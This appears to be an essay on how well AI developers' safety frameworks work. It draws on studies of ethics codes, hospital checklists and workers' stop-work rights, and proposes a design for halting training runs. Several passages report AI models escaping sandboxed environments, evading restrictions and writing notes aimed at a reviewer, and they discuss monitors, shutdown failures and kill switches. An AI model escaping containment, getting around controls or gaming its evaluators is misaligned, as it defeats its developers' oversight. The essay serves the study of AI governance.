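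In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of companies' codes of conduct for managers and employees. Researchers found a clear benefit in 28 studies (35%), a weak one in 13 (16%), no significant relationship in 26 (33%) and mixed results in 11 (14%). In the remaining study, by the Ethics Resource Center, codes alone were associated with worse perceptions of conduct at work, while codes combined with ethics training and an ethics office were associated with better ones.

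These shares are a poor guide to how often codes work. A study too small to detect a modest benefit counts as finding no effect, and the sorting is loose, since one study of American manufacturers appears under three of the five headings. Kaptein had helped more than 40 companies write codes as a consultant, so he had some reason to want a more favourable result.

Kaptein and Schwartz attribute the differing results mainly to how researchers did the studies. Researchers disagreed on whether a statement of values counted as a code or only specific rules did. They also measured different outcomes, such as less fraud or a better company reputation. In 61% of the studies, researchers relied on people's impressions of conduct, and such questionnaires tended to produce favourable answers. One survey found that 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, but that figure doesn't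 measure the code's effect on conduct. Only four studies used reasonably objective records, and only three followed a company over time.

The objective records are hard to interpret too. The study of manufacturers counted the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against 485 companies between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. A company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to write a code, which would hide a real benefit. Kaptein and Schwartz add that a company with a code may be an easier target for regulators. Schiphol airport in the Netherlands avoided this problem by comparing its own records from before and after it introduced a code. After six months, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. But there was no second airport for comparison, and enthusiasm for a new code often fades.

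One experiment tested a situation close to that of an employee who wants to object to a launch. Participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report that the boss's own superior had already signed. The error made a project that would only break even look profitable. The boss asked them to sign the false version and destroy the correct figures. Some participants were told that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, and others that the code did not cover the situation. Their decisions differed by only 3%. The experimenters concluded that codes do little. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the result shows only that a boss has more influence than a code. That is true, but the result is still discouraging for an employee who wants to object.

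Later work has mostly found that a code's effect depends on how the company communicates, enforces and acts on it. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. Having a code made no detectable difference by itself, but enforcing one was strongly associated with better choices. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) measured a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers acted on it. Together with the code's existence, these factors explained 32% of the variation in the unethical behaviour people had observed. The code's existence alone explained very little, and under some conditions a code made things worse.

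Such studies may overstate the effect of enforcement. The same employee often rates both how well the company enforces its code and how people behave, and someone who likes the company will tend to rate both highly. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis on this literature, reports that many of the primary studies are poor and that there are few meta-analyses.

### What employees think the programme is for

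Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies. They asked about seven results of an ethics programme, including less misconduct, more requests for advice, and more willingness to give managers bad news or report violations. Having a formal document mattered little, so Kaptein and Schwartz list this survey among those that found no significant benefit from codes. Employees' beliefs about the programme mattered much more. Results were best where employees thought the company was trying to live by shared values, its leaders cared about ethics, it treated staff fairly, and its actions matched its policies.

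Treviño and colleagues found that the most damaging factors were a culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest, and a belief that the programme existed "only to protect top management from blame". *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* describes a separate survey at a large financial company, in which employees who saw their programme as affirming values reported better results on seven measures. Those who saw it as policing compliance also reported better results, but on only four of the seven.

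The surveys cannot show whether trust in leaders makes a programme work or whether good conduct at a company makes staff trust its leaders. Even so, the concern that a programme may exist to shield leaders from blame applies to safety frameworks. If a framework lets a few senior people approve a launch and record that they followed the procedure, staff could see it either as a check on those people or as protection for them.

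### Named people and outside pressure

Studies of affirmative action have better data, because American employers above a certain size must report the sex and race of their workforce to the government every year. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, combined these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted its diversity programmes. They compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in how much employers cared about diversity.

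The programmes that put somebody in charge did best. The table gives each group's share of managers in the year of adoption, and its estimated share with the programme in place.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee from across the company | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
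| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Training for managers | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Grading managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |

The committee's effect on black women was an increase of almost 30%, but that was only four more managers in every thousand. Training helped white women only at workplaces that had also made somebody responsible for results, probably because managers with production targets neglect a goal that is everyone's responsibility. The comparison is imperfect, because an employer that had just started to care about diversity might appoint a committee and promote more women in the same year.

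An earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors by the economist Jonathan Leonard, which Kalev and colleagues discuss, found that employers almost never reached the hiring goals they wrote for themselves. The goals were far too optimistic, but they still moved hiring in the intended direction. This counts against Karnofsky's view that a target has to be achievable to be useful. The cases may differ because contractors who missed a goal tried again the next year, whereas a company that missed ASL-4 would have had to pause.

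Government pressure had effects of similar size. A federal compliance review raised the odds that a manager was a white woman by about 8%, and a discrimination lawsuit raised them by about 15%, compared with 19% for a committee. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel also studied government pressure in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. These plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of compliance were less likely to follow through.

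Customers can do some of a regulator's work. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese firms certified under international management standards and found that firms followed the standards more closely when customers cared about compliance, checked it, and were likely to punish lapses. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating without Mandates*, reviewed voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that the best ones depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation. The effects researchers could detect were generally small. Formal compliance management systems, in which a firm lists its legal duties, assigns each to somebody and tracks progress, are likewise associated with fewer violations, though the gains are modest.

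The closest precedent for developers adopting frameworks together is less encouraging. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association made its members adopt a shared code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In the years they studied, no outsider had to certify that members followed the code, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without complying.

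### Hospital checklists

Hospitals offer the best measurements of what a short written rule can do, because infections and deaths are frequent enough to count. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care specialist, led a Michigan project to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. His team published the results in 2006 as *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. The checklist had five items: wash hands, cover the patient and staff with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter in the groin, and remove unnecessary catheters.

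The infection rate fell sharply and stayed low for 18 months. But the 103 units that reported data had adopted much more than a list. In each unit, a doctor and a nurse led the team, a cart held all the supplies, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Infection-control staff who did not work for the units counted the infections using national definitions, and the units saw their own rates regularly. The surgeon Atul Gawande reported in the New Yorker in 2007 that each hospital also had to assign a senior executive to visit the unit every month. The executives discovered that fewer than a third of the units stocked chlorhexidine soap, a problem that doctors and nurses could not have fixed.

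Gawande also helped develop a checklist for surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced it in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team reads the list aloud at three points in the operation. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity and the surgical site, and having everyone introduce themselves. Deaths fell by almost half. The share of patients who received all six basic precautions that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, so teams were still often skipping steps even while researchers watched.

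Governments and hospitals adopted the surgical safety checklist quickly, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted the checklist, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

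The table shows these results alongside those of two later studies. One is a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015). The other, *Matching Michigan* (2013) by Julian Bion and colleagues, describes an English attempt to repeat the Michigan project.

| Place | Size | Before, or without the checklist | After, or with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, intensive care | 103 units | 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 1.4 |
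| England, intensive care | 196 adult units | 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 1.5 |
| Eight hospitals, surgery | About 7,700 patients | 11.0% complications, 1.5% deaths | 7.0%, 0.8% |
| Ontario, surgery | About 215,000 operations | 3.9% complications, 0.71% deaths | 3.8%, 0.65% |
| Norway, surgery | About 4,500 operations | 19.9% complications, 1.6% deaths | 11.5%, 1.0% |

### Why Ontario's hospitals saw so little

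Lucian Leape, a Harvard physician and a founder of the patient safety movement, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. They reported using it in more than 90% of operations, but they were reporting to a government that had ordered them to use it. They had also received little of the training and local support that the original eight hospitals got. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, which relied on researchers watching operations rather than on hospitals' own reports, found that surgical teams did not use checklists as intended.

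Urbach's Ontario hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate started at 0.71%. Among the original eight hospitals, the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four in poorer countries. It fell from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in richer countries, which might have been chance.

Another possibility is that the early results overstated the checklist's effect. Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, without a comparison group of hospitals, so any other improvement at the time would have been credited to the checklist. In English intensive care, for example, infections fell by more than half, but they were already falling before staff were trained, and the fall did not speed up afterwards. Bion and colleagues thought it was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections.

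The many smaller studies are inconclusive. One review of 25 of them, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, includes an American study of almost 7,000 patients. Overall rates of death and wound infection barely changed, but infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. The researchers had analysed seven kinds of surgery separately, so even if the checklist did nothing, there would be a 30% chance of at least one result looking significant, assuming the results were independent.

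Ontario's study was also less conclusive than people often assume. If the small drop in deaths was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. Plausible results ranged from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving of deaths but not a smaller benefit that any hospital would want. The study also relied on administrative records, which probably missed many complications, since trained observers elsewhere found far higher rates.

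The Norwegian trial is the strongest evidence that checklists can help in a rich country, because it randomised when each surgical department started using them. However, staff also received training. Checklists probably prevent complications when hospitals put effort into introducing them, but fewer than the first studies suggested. Government orders to report checklist use seem to achieve little.

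### Applying the findings to AI developers

AI developers would find frequent measurement the hardest part of the hospital work to copy. Michigan's units could see within months whether they were improving, but frameworks are meant to prevent events that may never happen. Suppose a developer without a framework has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a framework halves that chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need records covering about 4,700 company-years with frameworks and as many without. The twelve or so companies that have frameworks would need almost 400 years to accumulate the records with frameworks.

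Developers can measure some things more often, such as the number of jailbreaks found, the time taken to fix them, and the share of conversations that pass through a filter. Routinely comparing total traffic with filtered traffic would probably have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms long before eleven months had passed. Like records of whether doctors washed their hands, these measures are useful only if the step they track prevents harm. Hospitals had good evidence that chlorhexidine did, but no developer has evidence of that quality for its safeguards against a state-backed hacker.

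Who does the counting also matters. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, writes that even a firm's own managers struggle to judge whether their compliance programme works. Michigan's infection counts came from people inside the hospital whose jobs did not depend on the unit's results and who used a definition written elsewhere. An AI developer could immediately give the counting to staff outside the teams that build and launch models, but it would have no outside definition to use, because the industry has not agreed on how to measure the pace of AI research or the strength of a safeguard. Evaluators such as METR, now working inside Anthropic, are better placed than the company to develop one.

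Anthropic and OpenAI both have somebody in charge of their frameworks, which the findings of Kalev and colleagues suggest should help. Unlike the diversity managers in that study, however, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also decides whether to launch the company's products. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks more like the study's successful committees, since its members come from different parts of the company. The study gives some reason to worry about OpenAI's reorganisation of its preparedness staff in 2026, if it turned one team's main job into a small part of several people's jobs. It also offers only mild support for Anthropic's plan to let performance reviews reflect missed Roadmap goals, because grading individual managers on diversity helped white women slightly and set black men back.

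Outside pressure on developers is growing from state laws, the European Commission and possibly investors. Short and Toffel's results suggest that this pressure will make companies take their own frameworks more seriously if regulators watch closely enough to notice lapses. The results also suggest that developers that adopted frameworks before anyone threatened them are more likely to follow through. But nobody was watching in 2023, so a developer that volunteered then resembles a member of Responsible Care as much as a plant that volunteered under the Clean Air Act.

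Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 effort fits the research on visible leadership well, because staff knew that executives wanted the filters. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could have the opposite effect, whatever the grounds, if remaining staff conclude that the company's actions do not match its policies. Treviño's survey questions would show whether they have drawn that conclusion. A developer could ask its employees anonymously every year whether they think the framework exists to reduce danger or to protect executives, and publish the answers.

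Hospitals and AI developers differ most in what they give up by following their rules. A surgeon who reads out a checklist loses a couple of minutes and shares the patient's interest in a good result. The ASL-3 filters were somewhat similar, since they took months of work but let the launch go ahead. Holding back a finished model may lose a company much of its lead, and the people at risk from the model are mostly outsiders. The studies of pollution and hiring are better guides to that decision, because the rules there also conflicted with what managers wanted. They found small gains at best, mainly where a government was collecting the figures.

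## The right to stop work in hazardous industries and what it offers AI developers

Some industries let workers as well as managers stop dangerous work. A worker with this stop-work authority can halt the work before making the case for it, whereas an AI engineer who worries about a training run usually has to persuade somebody senior before anything happens.

### Four versions of the right

At Toyota, a worker who finds a fault or falls behind pulls a cord above the assembly line (some plants now use a button). A light and a tune call the team leader, and the line stops only if the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Because most pulls don't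 stop the line, a needless one causes little disruption.

Offshore oil workers in the United States have a broader right. *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies to let everyone on a facility stop work or decline a task "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant harm to the environment. (SWA is stop-work authority, and SEMS is the safety management system that every operator must have.) The person in charge of the job must shut it down in an orderly way. Work resumes when whoever holds "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger has passed or never existed, and records the decision in writing.

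*Good-faith challenges; procedures for notification*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, lets railway workers refuse to operate a track-maintenance machine if they believe in good faith that it is unsafe or breaks the rules. The employer cannot make them run it until the challenge is resolved. In 2008 the Federal Railroad Administration also gave train crews the right to make good-faith challenges to orders about jobs such as pushing cars and setting switches. The railroad may give the job to another worker in the meantime, but only if it tells that worker about the challenge and they do not object too. If the two sides cannot agree, an officer who did not give the order decides, and the worker can put a protest on record.

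The general right to refuse dangerous work is narrower. A US regulation protects employees who reasonably believe that a task could kill or seriously injure them and who have no time to call an inspector. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen through which a colleague had fallen to his death twelve days earlier. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them.

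| Right | Who may call a halt | Who restarts the work | An honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the line | The team leader | Usually stops nothing |
| Offshore stop-work authority | Anyone on the facility | One named person, in writing | No reprisal |
| Railway good-faith challenge | The employee who received the order | The two sides by agreement, or another officer | Protected if the belief was in good faith |
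| Refusing dangerous work in the US | The employee in danger, for their own task | The employer, who may ask someone else | Protected if the belief was reasonable |

The general right to refuse dangerous work would give an AI researcher almost no protection, because a dangerous model rarely threatens the person working on it. The railway rule fits better because a worker only has to believe that an order breaks a safety rule, not prove that someone is in immediate danger of death.

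### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether the cement in the well was holding back oil and gas. They released the pressure and watched whether it returned. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, while a second line into the same well showed none, although the two readings should have matched. A supervisor attributed the difference to heavy drilling fluid pressing on a rubber seal. The others accepted this, and BP's representatives on the rig judged the test a success. That evening gas reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people.

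BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, had both told workers that anyone could stop an unsafe job. The presidential commission on the disaster reported in 2011 that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. So nobody on the rig could point to a pass mark that the well had missed. The job was about six weeks late and cost roughly $1 million a day, which added pressure to accept a reassuring explanation.

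Fear may have played a part too. A survey a few weeks earlier had found the rig relatively strong on many aspects of safety, but 46% of the crew who answered felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. After the explosion, a supervisor went to the bridge to disconnect the rig from the well. By his account, the captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. He pressed the button anyway, but the disconnection failed.

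American regulators made stop-work authority compulsory in offshore oil and gas operations in 2013. Most of the rule repeated what the Deepwater Horizon's crew already had on paper. The more useful additions were probably the requirements to record decisions to restart work in writing and to settle in advance who had the final say, because command of the rig had been unclear during the emergency. The crew had also talked themselves out of recognising the danger, and a right to stop work does little for people who do not recognise it.

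### Why workers do and do not stop

There are few studies of people deciding to stop work. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held focus groups and concluded that stopping depends on more than an individual's willingness. Workers worried about how others would respond, whether anyone would believe them and whether they would keep their jobs. They also disagreed about how dangerous the work was. They said explicit procedures and stop-work policies helped, because a worker could give the policy as the reason for stopping. This supports the hope that a safety framework gives AI staff something to invoke, though the study relied on workers' accounts and did not measure the effect.

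SHRM, an association of personnel managers, lists similar reasons workers don't use the right, including being new to the job or the crew, intimidation, and colleagues who say they have always worked this way. Contractors have another reason to stay silent, because the client can ask their employer not to send them back. Offshore workers in the North Sea have complained about this for decades and call it "not required back". Most of the people aboard the Deepwater Horizon worked for contractors.

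However, the later study *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that repair crews at a water utility often stopped work. It drew on three months of observation, including shifts with six crews. One-person crews handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better tools or more people. Nobody made the crews justify stopping, and they did not think of it as a safety decision.

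The company's safety checklists had much less effect. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator who had not opened the checklist found that a job lay inside a rail corridor and called for a rail observer. Nearly every crew said that some items on their lists were impossible to satisfy. They carried on because the next crew would have faced the same conditions, so stopping would have delayed the job without making it safer. Crews felt more pressure to continue when customers were without water or when no replacement crew was available.

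Havinga and colleagues studied ten operators at one employer, where managers evidently listened, and most of the stops they saw concerned tools or staffing. The study therefore cannot show whether the same people would have stopped a job costing $1 million a day. But it suggests that permission to stop matters less than having somewhere better to send the work. An engineer who doubts that a training run is secure would find it easier to interrupt the run if the company had a more isolated cluster ready for it. Havinga and colleagues also warn that stop-work policies can turn the right to stop into a duty and make it easier to blame workers after an accident.

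### What AI developers have

No leading AI developer has publicly given all its staff, or even all its safety staff, the right to halt a training run, the internal use of a model or a release. Anthropic's staff can file complaints through its reporting channel, but a complaint does not stop the work while the company investigates. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect an incident and leaves the response to designated teams.

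OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the closest thing those teams have to a stop-work right. It expects them to pause work when they cannot dismiss a serious alert in time. The right belongs to whoever is on call, and an automated alert triggers it. An engineer who notices something the monitors have missed has weaker grounds for stopping work.

OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May event was, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but has not published them. A right to stop work might have helped in May, but only if the people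 who saw the behaviour had understood it better than their leaders later did.

OpenAI's new controls had their first public test on 20 September, when a model in a supposedly offline environment found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, someone should have paused the run roughly two hours sooner.

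OpenAI then stopped training and running its most capable models. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, the company said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked the system again to look for others. These conditions are more specific than its earlier practice. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of another model after the model got around its restrictions, then restored limited access under new monitoring. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company did so without publishing the standard that the new safeguards had to meet. The post also points out that almost all the numbers in developers' frameworks describe when to act rather than when it is safe to start again.

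Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several times the company interrupted its own work. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the summer's break-ins it paused higher-risk training for several weeks. The company does not say whether any employee could have ordered these halts alone. It admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

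Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A written right to halt would be one way to make pauses more predictable.

### A design with three rules

Suppose the developer of Heron gives 200 people the right to call a halt, which is about the number of people to whom Anthropic promises an unredacted Risk Report. If each person has a 1% chance of calling a mistaken halt in any month, the company should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 mistaken halts a month. If a real danger comes up once in two years, there will be about 48 false alarms for every true one. Managers would soon treat halts as a nuisance, much as Anthropic's reviewers learned to dismiss warnings.

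The company could require a second person to agree. If colleagues support a mistaken call one time in ten, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.2 a month, or one every five months. But colleagues will also reject some correct calls. If each colleague supports a correct call six times in ten, letting the caller ask up to three colleagues raises the chance of support from 60% to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. It also raises the chance of support for a mistaken call to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, which means a false alarm about every two months. These figures assume that colleagues judge independently, and people on the same team rarely do.

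Waiting for agreement before stopping work is dangerous. Roads & Bridges' *Stopping Work is a Leadership Skill* argues that requiring permission weakens the stop-work authority a company means to give. When the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipelines they shared with it. The public inquiry found that a manager on one of them had been reluctant to shut down without approval from shore.

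If one person can stop a training run for four hours, two mistaken halts a month would take up eight hours out of about 720, or 1.1%. A three-month run would finish about a day late. A developer can therefore let one person order a short halt and require a second person for a long one.

| | Training run | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt | One person for four hours, two to extend it | One person for a single task or team, two for the whole company | Two people from different teams |
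| What stops | The run, after saving a copy | The model's access to tools and systems | The launch, for up to three working days |
| Who restarts | A safety lead outside the training team | The head of security | A board member who did not approve the launch |

Halting a training run loses little work because the team can resume from the saved copy. Suppose an engineer sees Heron sending traffic out of an environment that should have no outside connection. The engineer stops the run and calls the safety lead, who has four hours to find the cause. If the lead needs longer, the engineer and one colleague can extend the halt, or the team can move the run to the more isolated cluster.

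Before stopping internal use of a model, the developer has to consider what else depends on it. Staff may be using Heron to monitor other models or look for security flaws, so cutting it off everywhere could remove a safeguard. The offshore rule deals with a similar problem by requiring the person in charge to stop the job in an orderly way. The developer could keep an older model ready to take over the monitoring, and let one person cut off a single misbehaving agent immediately.

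A launch can wait for a second opinion because nobody outside the company has the model yet. Someone other than the executive who approved the launch should review the halt, for the same reason that the railway rule sends a disputed order to a different officer. After a launch, an immediate shutdown could hurt customers who depend on the model. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposes that developers plan in advance how to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous. Staff with the right to halt could trigger a restriction, such as switching off one ability, and leave a full withdrawal to leadership. Neither measure works once a company has published the model's weights, because the company cannot recall the copies.

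The grounds for a halt matter as much as the numbers. Before each run or launch, the company could list the conditions its approval depends on, such as the environment having no internet access and the filters being on for every customer. Anyone on the list of 200 could then call a halt because a condition had failed, without proving that the failure was dangerous. The researcher who found that Heron's biology filter had an undisclosed exemption would have clear grounds to call one.

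A restart would require written reasons, and the person who called the halt could add a protest to the record. The company could treat mistaken halts as the US Navy does. Havinga and colleagues cite 1987 research by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who described how the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can suspend flight operations. The Navy does not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong, and often congratulates one who was right.

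The company would also have to practise shutting its systems down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that there is "no actual red button" for AI, because a strong system runs on many computers at once. A monthly drill might have exposed the faulty shutdown at OpenAI before September. Such a drill would not show whether people could stop a system that was trying to evade them, and Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

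### Hidden dangers, divided experts and competitors

The right to halt is seriously limited when staff cannot see the danger, though this varies by activity. An oil worker may smell gas, but nobody can see that a model has become able to help an amateur build a weapon. Most of the evidence for that comes from tests that take weeks, and a four-hour halt would add little to them. Other problems are easier to notice. Engineers could see a model leaving its environment in May, and Anthropic's staff could see it writing to an imaginary reviewer. The list of conditions helps when the danger is hidden but a safeguard has visibly failed.

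Like staff at an AI developer, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon could not see the hazard directly and had to interpret a gauge to detect the gas. They had the right to stop work, but they used their judgement to explain the reading away. An AI developer that gave its staff the same right without written conditions for stopping could expect the same result.

Experts also disagree far more about AI than engineers do about gas leaks. Some staff at the leading companies think there is a substantial chance that AI development will end in catastrophe. If 200 people had the right to stop work, they would probably include several who held this view, and any one of them could sincerely halt every run. The offshore rule avoids this problem by requiring an imminent danger, but few AI hazards would meet that test. A failed condition is a better test, because people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe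 can still agree that a filter is off. An employee who objects to the AI race itself could not stop work on that ground, and could still only try to persuade leaders or leave.

The remaining objection is that a company that halts loses its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that progress may have to slow, but that no single company can slow down alone. This is a good argument against letting two employees stop a company for months, but a weak one against short halts. A short halt would delay a three-month run by about a day, far less than the several weeks of pauses that both companies accepted in 2026 after their models had broken into other people's systems. An early halt that prevents one such episode may even save time.

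Longer halts probably need agreement between companies. In their 2023 proposal *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause some of its work and notify its rivals, who would pause related work too. Everyone would resume after meeting agreed safety thresholds. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at different companies make a conditional pledge to slow down together. The proposal was inspired by biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Researchers who signed the pledge would not have to act alone, but companies could still hire people who had not signed.

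Competition law complicates any such agreement. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development has helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A government order would avoid both that problem and the fear of falling behind. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in an American mine can order miners out and have dangerous equipment taken out of service at once. An inspector with that power over AI training could halt a run that the company's staff were afraid to stop, and could apply the same standard to its competitors.
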